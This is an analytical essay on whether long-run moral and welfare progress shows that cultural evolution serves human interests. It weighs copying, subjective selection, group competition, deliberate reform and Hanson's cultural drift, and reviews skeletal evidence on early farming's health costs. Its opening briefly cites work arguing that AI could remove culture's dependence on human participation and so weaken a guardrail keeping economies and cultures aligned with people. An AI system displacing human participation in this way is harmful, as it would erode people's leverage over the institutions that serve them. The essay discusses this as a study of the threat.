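# Does long-run moral and welfare progress show that culture serves human interests?

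## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence for it?

Over the past three centuries, people in most countries have come to live longer, earn more and hold more legal rights, and states that once protected slavery have outlawed it. One explanation is that people try out ideas and practices, keep those that make their lives better and drop the others, so that over many generations the culture improves for the people who live by it. The general form of this explanation is the tracking claim, which is that cultural evolution tends in the long run toward what is good for the people who carry the culture.

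The claim matters mostly because it affects what people can expect of culture in the future. If culture has served people reliably whatever the conditions, they may trust it to keep doing so through unprecedented changes. If it did so only under certain conditions, the record justifies confidence only while those conditions last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the conditional view. They argue that economies, cultures and states have often been implicitly aligned with human interests because these systems could not run without human participation, and that AI could remove the need for it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes culture's dependence on human beings as a "weak but real guardrail" against the most destructive cultural patterns. Both works accept much of the tracking claim as an account of the past, but they give it very little support as a prediction.

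### Cultural evolution

Researchers who study cultural evolution typically define culture as information that affects people's behaviour and that they pick up from others through teaching, imitation and other social learning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Cultural Evolution*, 2007). By cultural evolution they mean only that a population's ideas, practices and norms change because people copy and keep some more than others. A cultural variant is one version of an idea, practice or norm that competes with other versions to be remembered and used.

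Jan Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* uses the everyday example of Black Forest cake, which exists in many versions. Some taste better, some use ingredients sold locally, some are easy to explain to a neighbour, and since Instagram, a version that photographs well may spread faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a home cook who has learned many recipes over the years. She makes most of them once or twice, and the few she cooks repeatedly are the ones that last.

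A kind of cake can spread because it tastes good, which benefits the person eating it, or because it looks good in photographs, which has no obvious benefit for the eater. So the fact that culture evolves doesn't settle whether it tracks human interests. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, notes that social scientists in the early twentieth century turned away from evolutionary ideas partly because they misread evolution as meaning inevitable progress through fixed stages.

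Some critics doubt that "evolution" is the right word for cultural change. Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued in 1999 that nothing in culture corresponds to biological reproduction and natural selection, and that the evolutionary scheme leaves out the power relations that explain social change. Most current researchers can accept the point about reproduction, because they assume only that cultural variants become more or less common and that how people learn helps to explain why. The tracking claim also requires that variants spread or last partly because they are good for people, and the objection about power bears directly on whether this is true.

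### Good by what standard?

People use at least four standards when they say that culture has done well, and writers easily switch between them because a culture that does well by one often does well by the others. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them. Preference satisfaction is how far they get what they want. Reproductive success is how many surviving descendants they leave. Moral progress is improvement in a society's norms, or in how it treats those its actions affect. The tracking claim is about welfare.

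What people want can be disastrous for their welfare, as it was for the Xhosa of southern Africa in 1856. As Kulveit tells it, a young woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if the people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle epidemic was already under way, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and within about a year some 40,000 people had starved. Kulveit comments that a vote would have favoured the killing. The Xhosa outlived the belief, and one reader of his essay pointed out that they now number more than nine million. Preferences are also a flawed standard because culture helps to form them, so a culture that taught people to want whatever it gave them would meet that standard perfectly.

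The clearest example for reproductive success is female genital cutting. Two to three million families a year have their daughters cut, although the procedure is painful, risky and medically unnecessary. To find out why, Howard and Gibson (2017), in *Fitness consequences of a socially learned behaviour*, used existing survey data to compare women's numbers of surviving children. Women who had been cut had more surviving children than other women where cutting was the norm, but fewer where it was rare. In an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), Howard explained that where cutting is the norm, it brings a woman status, support from other women and a better choice of husband. Howard and Gibson stress that "fitness" here means a genetic contribution to later generations and implies no benefit to health.

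Macfarlane (2017), in *Claims female genital mutilation can have evolutionary benefits are unproven*, objected that the researchers had drawn bold conclusions from very limited evidence. Standard questionnaire surveys are indeed weak evidence for a causal claim about marriage and status. But even if the finding were wrong, births and welfare would still be different standards, because a norm that makes a girl's marriage depend on an injury can raise births while lowering welfare. The survey data bear only on how often such norms actually do this.

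In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson judges cultures by whether they are adaptive, meaning whether the lineages that hold them persist. Three hundred years ago, he writes, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease quickly eliminated any that became maladaptive. He argues that health, wealth and peace have since weakened that pressure, and he suspects that the norms of the rich world have been drifting into maladaptation, with low fertility as the clearest sign. He says that a revival of poverty, war and disease might help, though at "obviously severe costs". By the standard of welfare, however, the famines were a harm, and their disappearance is one of the gains that the tracking claim has to explain.

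Moral progress is different again. Abolition took away slaveholders' control over people whose labour they had lived on, and slaveholders carried the culture too. Abolition increased welfare overall because the enslaved gained far more than the slaveholders lost, but not everyone gained. Concern for animals is a harder case. If it is moral progress, it benefits creatures that do not carry the culture, and sometimes leaves the people who do worse off. Welfare can also improve without moral progress, as when a vaccine lengthens lives without improving anybody's norms. The philosopher Allan Gibbard draws a similar distinction in his review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, a 2018 book by Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell. He writes that the fall in extreme poverty is an improvement when judged morally, but that this leaves open whether the prevailing morality, and its hold on people, improved.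 He thinks that both did.

### From a better world to a reliable culture

According to *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, a claim of moral progress needs a defensible standard and good evidence that changes meeting that standard took place. These are enough to show that the world got better, but that improvement justifies trust in culture only if four things are true.

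1. The gains are real, and general enough to reach most of the people who carry the culture.
2. Culture caused them.
3. Culture caused them because variants that served people spread further, or lasted longer, than variants that did not.
4. The conditions that gave those variants their advantage still hold and will go on holding.

Suppose a village takes up tea, and its burial register shows fewer deaths over the next thirty years. The parish clerk may have merely stopped recording infants, in which case there was no gain. The gain may have been real but caused by a new well. Or tea may have caused it, because making tea means boiling water, but the villagers drank it only because the squire did. In that case culture caused the gain by luck, since they would have copied him if he had preferred gin. The decline is evidence for the tracking claim only if families noticed that tea drinkers stayed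 well and copied them for that reason. Even then, the process works only while families can see who falls ill, which they could not do in a city of strangers.

Each step also lowers the confidence we should have in the whole chain. Someone who gives each of the four propositions an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole chain about 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

Philosophers have debated a similar argument. Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that societies have been converging on liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He reasoned that one would expect moral views to scatter if there were no objective moral truth, so the best explanation for the convergence is that people have gradually recognised that liberalism is correct. Cofnas (2019), in *A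 debunking explanation for moral progress*, accepts the convergence but disputes that views would otherwise scatter. He argues that most people dislike abuse and violence out of self-interest and resist them when they can. Prosperous societies also suppress violence better, and people who live with less violence empathise more easily. These two processes would produce the convergence whether or not liberalism is true, so the convergence alone supports neither side.

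Cofnas's explanation weakens the tracking claim less than it weakens Huemer's argument. If people press their own interests until the norms change, their culture could come to serve those interests. But in his account they succeed when an opportunity arises, and when two moral beliefs compete, the one whose supporters have more social and political clout wins. Whether a culture comes to serve people's interests in this way therefore depends on their power.

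### Rival explanations

The record might owe a good deal to luck. Jeroen Hopster, whose view Cofnas discusses, thinks that societies which trade goods and information and depend on one another will drift toward a shared moral outlook through conformity. He thinks it is partly an accident that the outlook they now share is fairly liberal. Cofnas disagrees because he finds a push toward liberal norms inside every society. But if Hopster is right, a hundred countries adopting the same norm should not be counted as a hundred separate successes.

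Material causes are another possible explanation. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality, which gives standing to outsiders, a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. People become less inclusive when they see strangers as a source of disease, violence or competition for food, and more inclusive when they feel safe. Because the perception of threat is enough, a demagogue can produce the same effect as hard times even when conditions are good. On this account, prosperity leads to inclusive norms, so if the prosperity came from coal or geography, culture deserves little of the credit. Cofnas doubts that this can explain all moral progress. He points out that men oppressed women because women had less power and men could disregard their wishes, not because men saw them as dangerous outsiders.

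Another rival explanation is leverage. Employers needed workers, and rulers needed soldiers, taxpayers and some degree of consent, so the people who supplied these could bargain. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that one could expect an uneven long-run trend toward including the interests of groups "capable of some degree of mobilization". Buchanan and Powell answer that concern has also spread to groups that pose no serious threat, including animals, so leverage can't explain everything. Leverage still deserves the closest attention of all the rival explanations, because it has the same implications as the tracking claim for most of the past but different ones for a future in which nobody needs the workers.

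Finally, some of the trend may be an effect of hindsight. *Whither Moral Progress?* argues that if we measure progress only by closeness to present values, even a random walk will look like steady improvement, because it ends at the values of the person judging it.

### An example with invented numbers

How much should a trend move anyone's opinion, then? Only as much as it is likelier under one explanation than under another. In symbols, for a trend E, the tracking claim T and a rival R:

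odds of T against R after seeing E = odds before × (chance of E if T is true ÷ chance of E if R is true)

Suppose, artificially, that exactly one of three explanations (tracking, leverage or luck) is true, and that each starts out equally likely. Suppose also that a long rise in living standards had an 80 per cent chance of happening under either tracking or leverage, and a 20 per cent chance under luck.

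| Explanation | Before | Chance of the trend | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 33% | 80% | 44% |
| Leverage | 33% | 80% | 44% |
| Luck | 33% | 20% | 11% |

Confidence in tracking has risen from 33 to 44 per cent, and someone who saw luck as the only alternative would be right to feel encouraged. But the odds between tracking and leverage are still even, and ten more trends that both explanations make equally likely would not change them.

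If we add two more trends, say longer lives and wider rights, with the same chances, and all three are independent, the chance of seeing them all is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, under luck and 51 per cent under tracking. The odds of tracking against luck are then 64 to 1. But if one cause, such as cheap energy, brings all three together or not at all, the second and third trends follow automatically from the first, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Huemer's argument is weakest on this point. *Testing Moral Progress* quotes his list of issues on which attitudes have moved the same way, including war, slavery, torture and women's suffrage. He thinks that explaining so many changes without moral truth means accepting large coincidences, but a shared cause would require none.

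We can separate tracking from leverage by looking at a case where they lead to different expectations. Consider people whose labour no employer needs and whose consent no ruler needs, and suppose their lives have a 60 per cent chance of improving if tracking is true and a 10 per cent chance if leverage is true. If we start by treating the two as equally likely, an improvement would raise the probability of tracking to about 86 per cent, and no improvement would lower it to about 31 per cent. Better treatment of animals would also count against leverage, but it would do little to support tracking, because animals do not carry the culture.

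## How could culture come to serve the people who carry it?

The tracking claim depends on a mechanism that makes practices more common when they are good for people. For example, villagers may take up tea because they can see that tea drinkers stay well. Researchers have proposed several such mechanisms, and each favours something slightly different from welfare.

### Copying people who do well

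People copy each other because nobody has time to work out everything alone, such as which mushrooms are safe to eat. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built many of the standard mathematical models of cultural evolution. The learners in these models use trial and error to adjust what they have picked up, prefer some variants for their content, and prefer to learn from healthy, successful or prestigious people. *The Varieties of Cultural Selection* similarly distinguishes content selection, which is roughly choosing what to copy, from source selection, which is roughly choosing whom to copy.

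Choosing whom to copy lets people benefit from practices that nobody understands. A young farmer who imitates the neighbour with the best harvest adopts her seed, planting dates, prayers and style of dress. If two of her ten habits explain the harvest, he gets both without knowing which they are. He also adopts the other eight, which may include harmful ones such as heavy drinking.

This kind of copying spreads whatever visibly successful people do. It improves welfare if people admire the kind of success that makes a life go well, and if the practice they copy helped produce that success. It goes badly wrong when people succeed by harming others. For example, in a slave society, an ambitious planter who copied the richest man in the district would have bought slaves.

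Boyd and Richerson accept that copying has a built-in drawback. To gain from what others know, people have to take most of their society's ways on trust, which also leaves them open to harmful beliefs. Their theory explains why a capacity for culture was advantageous on average over human evolution, but that is compatible with a great many bad customs. A practice that kills everyone who adopts it will die out because nobody is left to copy it, but very harmful practices can persist if they stop short of that.

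### Keeping what seems to work

The anthropologist Manvir Singh puts more weight on people's own judgement. His paper *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2025) starts from the fact that societies worldwide have developed similar complex traditions, including shamans, hero stories, dance songs and procedures for settling wrongs. He explains the similarity in four steps.

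1. People everywhere have similar goals. Natural selection has given them broad ones, such as food, status and security, and they set themselves smaller ones to get there, such as making it rain or quieting a baby.
2. They judge a custom as they judge any other means to an end, by how well it has worked before or by working out what it would probably do.
3. They keep, adjust and pass on whatever seems to work best. An earlier paper, Singh's *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, describes the result as "increasingly effective-seeming forms".
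4. Because goals and judgement are much alike everywhere, the traditions come out alike too.

In subjective selection, people keep the practices that they judge to work. Singh supports this idea with experiments in which people build paper planes or rice baskets and pass their designs on. Over successive generations of participants, the planes fly farther and the baskets hold more, because each participant judges the result and keeps what worked. But in these studies the experimenter sets the goal, and the builder sees the result almost at once. People get much poorer feedback on many of the practices that matter most for welfare.

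Handwashing is one of Singh's examples. Its benefits are large but delayed and irregular, so people find them hard to see. Suppose the children in a family have four bouts of diarrhoea a year on average, that washing hands cuts this to three, and that bouts strike independently and at random. In any given year, a family that washes will have more bouts than a neighbouring family that doesn't about 28 per cent of the time, and the same number about 14 per cent of the time. A sensible parent comparing the two households could easily conclude that washing is useless.

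A healing ritual can look effective even if it does nothing, because many patients would have recovered anyway. If nine in ten people recover from an illness without treatment, nine in ten will recover after a useless ritual. Singh adds that people tend to try doubtful remedies when the stakes are high and the outcome is unpredictable, plausibly because performing a useless ritual does less harm than missing a cure. Healers then compete for clients, who can't observe the spirits and so look for signs that a healer has unusual powers. In field experiments with the Mentawai of Indonesia, Singh and a colleague found that people inferred such powers from a shaman's self-denial. This competition can make healers steadily more impressive without improving their cures. One review reported shamanism in 29 of 33 hunter-gatherer societies.

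Singh argues that the theory is testable, though it might seem able to explain any custom by claiming that somebody found it useful. In his view, a proper hypothesis has to specify the goal and what makes the custom convincing, and once it does, it can be tested. For example, changing how effective a custom seems should change how much people use it, even if its real effectiveness stays the same. If that prediction holds, culture will track welfare only as well as people can tell what their customs do.

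Accurate judgement doesn't ensure that culture serves people if their goals are a poor guide to their welfare. Singh calls cheesecake and pornography technologies of pleasure, because they provide the reward without the benefit that the reward evolved to encourage. One of the 27 commentaries published with his article in July 2026 suggests that the theory readily predicts highly addictive digital interfaces. Another, *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, argues that goals are culturally constructed and change over time, which is one reason preferences are a flawed standard.

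### Whose goals?

A custom can also serve one person's goals and work against another's. Singh thinks people promote belief in punishing gods partly because they expect it to make *others* behave, and he notes that such beliefs are sometimes self-serving. He writes that the outcome with institutions depends on how far people's interests overlap and how much power each side has.

His own example of prison gangs shows how much this matters. In 1957, young Mexican American inmates of a California prison formed a group with exclusive, lifelong membership to defend themselves against other inmates. The group was so successful that it came to dominate the prison, and its members robbed inmates who belonged to no gang. Other prisoners founded similar gangs in response. Each gang served its members' goals, and joining one may well have made sense for each new inmate, but prisoners as a whole were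 not necessarily better off than before the gangs existed.

Several commentators asked Singh to deal more fully with power and influence. William Durham raised a similar objection in 1991, when he complained that Boyd and Richerson's approach was too individualistic because some people impose cultural variants on others, who have little say. Imposed norms aren't always bad for most people. On one account, which draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, coalitions of the majority controlled early human bands, so the norms they imposed could have suited most members. A king or a slaveholder has no such reason to impose norms that suit everyone else. Where power is very unequal, subjective selection predicts much the same as the leverage explanation, because the customs that last are those that satisfy the people who can enforce them.

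Another commentary argues that Singh's model explains why cultures are similar but not why moral progress happens. It treats the expansion of moral status and the decline of cruel punishment as principled departures from the model's predictions, and attributes them to empathy, reflection that overrides first impulses, and supporting institutions. Singh could answer that relieving another person's suffering is a goal like any other. That would save the theory, but he would then need to explain why this goal became so much stronger in some centuries than in others, which his account of universally shared goals doesn't do by itself.

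In his response, Singh reports that the commentators mostly endorsed the attention to goals and evaluation. He thinks many of the disputes reflect larger disagreements about how to study culture.

### Competition between groups

A custom can spread even if no individual prefers it, as long as groups with the custom outlast, absorb or are copied by groups without it. *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* gives three conditions for this. Groups must differ culturally, they must pass the differences on, and the differences must affect which groups succeed.

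This process favours the strength of the group. Members benefit when that strength depends on their being healthy, cooperative and willing to stay, but they may not when groups win by numbers alone. Farming may be a case in which groups grew while many of their members lived worse.

Competition of this kind can also be very slow. Singh cites a study by Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, who used the rate at which groups died out in New Guinea to estimate that a single beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. At that speed, the process could explain very little of what changed after 1800.

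Migration and imitation could work faster. *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?* discusses an essay in which Boyd and Richerson propose migration as a selective force in social change. If people move from societies where life is bad to societies where it is better, the better ones will grow, so this version of group selection comes fairly close to selecting for welfare. But it works only if people are free to leave and others will take them in. Singh says that researchers have yet to show that such migration mattered much. He also argues that when one group imitates another because its customs look useful, this is just subjective selection again.

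Another commentary advises against treating the two theories as rivals, because individual choices may provide the mechanisms on which group selection operates. As Singh notes, his example of prison gangs fits this view. Inmates chose rules for their own safety, and the gangs with effective rules then outcompeted other prisoners. Which part of such a process contributed most matters a good deal for the tracking claim, because people choosing for themselves at least try to improve their own lives.

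### Reform on purpose

People also change norms deliberately, by arguing, organising and passing laws, rather than waiting for better practices to arise by accident. *Cultural Selection* argues that human agency is important in explaining how practices improve over generations. Proposals tend to be adopted when they persuade enough people, or the right people. Reform is most likely to raise welfare when those affected can speak up, somebody measures the results and a failed reform can be undone.

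Philosophers disagree about whether reform tends to produce moral progress. *Moral Teleology* argues that the right mechanisms, matched with the right institutions, create steady pressure toward moral gains. In *Moral Progress for Better Apes*, May is more doubtful about a related theory from Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's *A Better Ape*. He objects that their model isn't inherently progressive and that other factors are more central to progress than the social integration they stress. The Xhosa cattle-killing was also a deliberate change that many people supported, so intention alone doesn't guarantee a good result. But reform is the only one of these mechanisms in which people can aim directly at the welfare of others, including those too weak to demand anything.

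### Has modern culture lost its steering?

Robin Hanson thinks that competition between groups was the main thing keeping cultures viable, and that modernity has nearly ended it. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he pictures cultures as a cloud of points that has to stay inside a moving region where cultures thrive. The cloud is likely to keep up if it contains many points, leaving the region has severe consequences, the region moves slowly, and the points don't wander much on their own.

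By his account, all four conditions held in 1700. There were many peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. They lived close to famine and resisted change, and the world around them took about a thousand years to change much. Since then, governments have merged the peasants into one or two hundred nations, whose elites have come to share a single culture. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and activists admired as heroes push norms in directions that have little to do with survival.

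In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson says conditions still look good for things individuals can easily vary, such as technology and business practices. He worries about norms that people have to share. An employee can't adopt her own rules for company paperwork, so bad rules disappear only if firms with better ones win. He believes selection between whole cultures matters more than selection within them, and he cites research on fragmented habitats and industries, which he says produced more lasting species and more innovation. When the interviewer asked how large the difference was, he called it substantial but gave no figure. In *Cultural Network Structure*, he concedes that counting cultures is a "sloppy" measure of variety, because what matters is who copies whom.

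The term "cultural drift" is slightly misleading here. *Cultural assemblage theory* uses it for random turnover and loss in small cultural populations, whereas Hanson includes changes that people campaigned for. One critic remarks that if a dictator kept imposing bad ideas, nobody would call it "policy drift". A campaign that responds to suffering isn't random with respect to welfare, even though it may take no account of a culture's survival.

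Falling fertility is Hanson's main example. He traces it to about half a dozen cultural trends that all lower fertility, a pattern he finds hard to explain unless the process that produced them has gone wrong. Standard growth models imply that innovation slows to a stop as population declines. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports his forecast that this will happen in about 50 to 100 years. Meanwhile, insular groups with many children would keep growing. Hanson says the Amish and Mennonites double every twenty years, and at that rate a population multiplies about a thousandfold in two centuries.

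*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies, cultural selection is working as it should. The losses Hanson mentions, such as less innovation and liberality, are losses by the standards of the culture he wants his audience to look at from outside.

The reply is right about the standard. Hanson measures whether a culture will last, and a couple whose two children both survive may live far better than a couple in 1700 who buried four of their seven. Some readers of his blog go further and argue that what he calls maladaptation is often people dropping harsh norms once survival no longer depends on them. Weaker selection could well have freed people in this way. But it also lets harmful norms persist that competition would once have removed, so whether people gain depends on how well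 individual judgement and reform guide culture instead. Hanson's point about innovation is also partly about welfare, because if he is right that population decline will end innovation, people born later will go without cures and comforts they would otherwise have had.

### What each mechanism predicts

These mechanisms can all produce a century of improvement, but they differ about where the gains should come first and who should get them.

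| Mechanism | What the record should contain | What would be surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the successful | Practices spreading outward from rich and prestigious people and countries, useless habits along with useful ones | Norms spreading upward from poor or despised groups |
| Subjective selection | Early gains where results are quick and visible, late ones where they are slow or irregular; norms shifting toward groups as they gain power | Large gains for people who have no power |
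| Cultural group selection | Change over centuries, or faster change through migration and imitation; strong groups whose members are sometimes worse off | Norms that weaken a group but spread anyway |
| Deliberate reform | Argument and organised campaigns before the change; some gains for people who could not demand them | Norms changing first and the arguments following |
| Hanson's cultural drift | Rapid progress in technology while shared norms become worse at sustaining a population | Fertility recovering without high-fertility groups replacing others |

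A single change can fit several rows. Campaigners might persuade one rich country to abandon a cruel punishment, and a dozen others might then copy it for the sake of their reputations. The final map would look the same if each country had decided independently, so the order of events is often better evidence than the outcome.

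## Did farming and the first states make most people worse off?

People began farming about 12,000 years ago, first in the Fertile Crescent of south-west Asia and later, independently, in places such as China and Mesoamerica. Farming then spread across most of the inhabited world, and few cultural practices have replaced the alternatives so completely. But many archaeologists think that early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. If they are right, farming is an early and very large example of a practice spreading even though the people who practised it lived worse.

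### Height, teeth and bone

To judge the health of people who died 7,000 years ago, archaeologists look for traces of childhood hunger and illness in their skeletons. Long spells of either slow a child's growth, which can make the adult shorter. They can also leave grooves in the tooth enamel and porous patches on the skull.

In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos drew on more than twenty studies of such traces in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*. *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011) reports that health declined in 19 of the 21 societies the book followed into farming. The book was controversial at first, but according to EarthSky, researchers in the field soon widely accepted the link between farming and worse health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling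 height in 14 analyses from several continents. It also lists exceptions, some in regions that took up wet-rice farming.

Some of the lost height could be due to ancestry, since migrants brought farming to much of Europe and may have been genetically shorter than the hunter-gatherers already there. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to estimate how tall people's genes would have made them. By this estimate, European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall, and genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived.

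Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), tried to separate the effects of genes and childhood conditions on height. They studied 167 prehistoric Europeans using both ancient DNA and height estimates from the bones. They compared each person's estimated height with the height expected from the person's sex and a genetic score that predicts height in modern Europeans. Relative to this expectation, people of the Neolithic, the period of Europe's first farmers, were 3.8 cm shorter than earlier foragers. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time.

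The result is fragile. When the researchers also adjusted for ancestry across the whole genome, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, a difference that chance would produce about 12 per cent of the time. They think this adjustment overcorrects, because it partly counts the same genes twice. But they had only 23 skeletons from before farming, and the genetic score explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in height. They also acknowledge that an earlier study by Cox and colleagues, with more than a thousand skeletons, found similar average heights in Europe just before and just after the change to farming.

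The widest survey complicates the story further. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, measured 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. They sorted them by date instead of labelling each one a forager or a farmer. In most regions people had begun to shrink before they farmed, and average height reached its lowest point between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago. After that the regions diverged:

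| Region | Height after farming began or spread |
|---|---|
| Levant | Broadly stable from 9,000 to 3,000 years ago, after a long earlier decline among men |
| China | Mostly stable, with a late decline among women |
| South Asia | Falling for both sexes over roughly the past 10,000 years |
| Central and Northern Europe | Rising from about 8,000 to 7,000 years ago, possibly helped by milk |

Stock and colleagues conclude that reliance on domesticated plants can't by itself explain these trends. They suggest that bodies changed less where people domesticated local species slowly and kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years. Migration could also have caused some of the regional differences. Most of the oldest skeletons they studied come from Europe and south-west Asia.

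Averages also hide differences within communities. Research on Early Neolithic Europeans that combined bone measurements with ancient DNA found that women in north-central Europe were short, although their genetic scores for height matched the men's. Both sexes showed signs of hard childhoods, so the researchers suspect that these communities gave boys more help in recovering. If they are right, the communities' customs served boys better than girls.

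### Why sicker skeletons can mean healthier people

In *The Osteological Paradox*, the anthropologists Wood, Milner and colleagues (1992) questioned whether anyone could read health so directly from skeletons. The problem begins with the fact that a cemetery contains only the dead. Wright and Yoder (2003), in *Recent progress in bioarchaeology*, name its two main parts. One is selective mortality, meaning that the frailest people of any age are the most likely to die. The other is hidden differences in how frail people were to begin with.

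Suppose the same infection strikes 100 children in each of two villages. The infection marks bone slowly, so a child who dies within weeks leaves an unmarked skeleton, while a child who survives carries the marks for life. In the first village, 80 children die quickly and 20 survive. In the second, where children are better fed, 30 die quickly and 70 survive. An archaeologist who later examined all 200 skeletons would find marks on 20 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second, and could easily conclude that the second village was less healthy.

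Height is open to the same objection. If famine kills the most stunted children, the survivors will be fairly tall as adults. Vercellotti, Piperata and colleagues therefore warn that a population's tallness may reflect harsh selection rather than good conditions. So a shorter farming population could include people who would have died young as foragers.

The paradox considerably weakens the older studies, many of which relied on counting marks. Marciniak and colleagues' sample gives another reason for caution. Among skeletons complete enough to check for all three kinds of mark, 14 of 18 Neolithic people had at least one, but so did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, when heights had recovered. Relative to their expected heights, people with marks were only about 1 cm shorter than people without them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

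But the paradox shows only that worse bones are compatible with better health, not that better health is likely. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives independent reasons to expect that early farmers were ill more often: they ate a narrower range of nutrients, ran a greater risk of famine and lived in settled places where infections spread. The evidence as a whole makes a decline in health probable in many regions, though the decline was not universal and its size is uncertain. The case against the tracking claim also doesn't depend only on bones, because farming could have spread for reasons that had little to do with health.

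### How a worse living could spread

In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), Bowles estimated that farming yielded about 1,040 kilocalories per hour of work, compared with about 1,660 for foraging. He used records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools, and counted the time spent processing food and replacing seed and spoiled grain. After he adjusted for risk and for the wait between planting and eating, farmers got a little under three-fifths of what foragers did. These estimates are evidence against the simplest explanation for farming, that it was an easier way to get food.

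These are estimates from modern peoples, and the foraging figures vary widely. But most of the known biases make early farming look better compared with foraging. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops that their predecessors improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers live largely on land that farmers didn't want. The main bias in the other direction is that modern farmers are often short of land, and Bowles raised their yield figures by about 8 per cent to allow for it. He told WGBH's *Why humans took up farming* (2013) that, overall, farming "was not a bargain."

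A sensible forager might still have planted some crops. Suppose she spends most of the week gathering nuts and hunting game, which bring in plenty of food, and her last few hours digging roots for 500 kilocalories an hour. If a patch of barley would yield 1,000 an hour, she gains by growing barley instead of digging roots, even though her foraging averages much more than 1,000. The argument weakens as she farms more, because she then has to give up the nuts and game. Bowles therefore thinks individual choice explains why people farmed a little, but does not explain well why they came to depend on farming completely.

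He explains the dependence by birth rates and weapons. Foragers move camp often, which makes small children hard to raise, and settling down makes it easier. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* likewise links settled life to shorter gaps between births. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that early farmers had smaller bodies while their population grew. It suggests that energy may have gone into fighting disease and having children at the expense of growth. If farmers' numbers rise by just half a per cent a year while those of neighbouring foragers stay level, farmers will be twelve times as numerous after 500 years. Stored grain and livestock were also worth stealing, so farming groups had reason to arm themselves, and could then use their weapons and numbers to take their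 neighbours' land. In Britain, farmers from the continent largely replaced the foragers.

Farming also required people to accept that a harvest belonged to those who had grown it. Foragers generally shared food as they got it, so anyone who cleared and weeded a field would have done the work alone and then divided the harvest. Property rights are also central to a later model, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?*, along with small groups and a reluctance to change. In that model, farming can emerge without being more productive than foraging.

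The economist Andrea Matranga gives an explanation more favourable to farming. He argues that seasons became more extreme around the end of the last ice age, and that people settled down to store food for the bad months. They may have eaten less on average than nomads but starved less often within the year, which could well have left them better off. Bowles's figures suggest a drawback. A community that depends on one or two crops can lose a whole year's food at once, and keeping grain for longer exposes it to rot, pests and theft.

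Matranga argues that people chose to store food because it met a need they could feel, much as Singh's theory of subjective selection would predict. Farming could also spread without anyone judging it the better life, where farmers outbred or displaced foragers. Both processes probably operated, in different places and at different stages, but the second gives no reason to think that farming spread because it was good for people.

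### What happens when the harvest doubles

Even a method that produced more food might not have raised living standards for long. In a Malthusian economy, more food means that more children are born or survive, and the larger population consumes the extra food.

Suppose 100 people live in a valley that yields 100 units of grain a year, and that births equal deaths when each person has one unit. A new crop doubles the harvest to 200 units. For simplicity, assume the harvest depends only on the land, so extra workers add nothing. Assume also that the population's growth rate is proportional to each person's surplus over one unit, and is 1 per cent a year when people have two units each.

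| Years after the new crop | People | Grain per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 139 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 163 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 186 | 1.07 |
| 300 | 195 | 1.03 |

The first few generations live noticeably better, so a family that adopts the crop because its neighbours are eating well has judged correctly. Three centuries later there are almost twice as many people, but they are barely better fed than people were before the crop arrived. The tracking claim is about how well people's lives go, so the additional lives don't support it, even if they are a gain in themselves.

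Farmers could end up worse off than foragers if settled life also makes children easier to raise. Suppose births now match deaths when each person gets 0.8 units. The population then grows to 250, and everyone gets a fifth less than their ancestors did before the crop. Disease, by contrast, kills people and so leaves more grain for the survivors, which means a farming village could be adequately fed and still very unhealthy.

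This mechanism is not specific to farming. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, point out that foragers also improved their methods over time, which apparently increased their numbers. They cite work by Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor that supports the Malthusian account for the pre-industrial world in general.

### Grain and the tax collector

Mayshar and colleagues argue that rulers appeared where people depended on food that was easy to take. Cereals ripen at the same time, have to be stored and are easy to transport. Cassava can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, and it rots soon after digging, so a tax collector would find it hard to seize and transport. They dispute the traditional account, in which states arose because farming produced a surplus that could support rulers, soldiers and priests, arguing that population growth would have absorbed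 the surplus.

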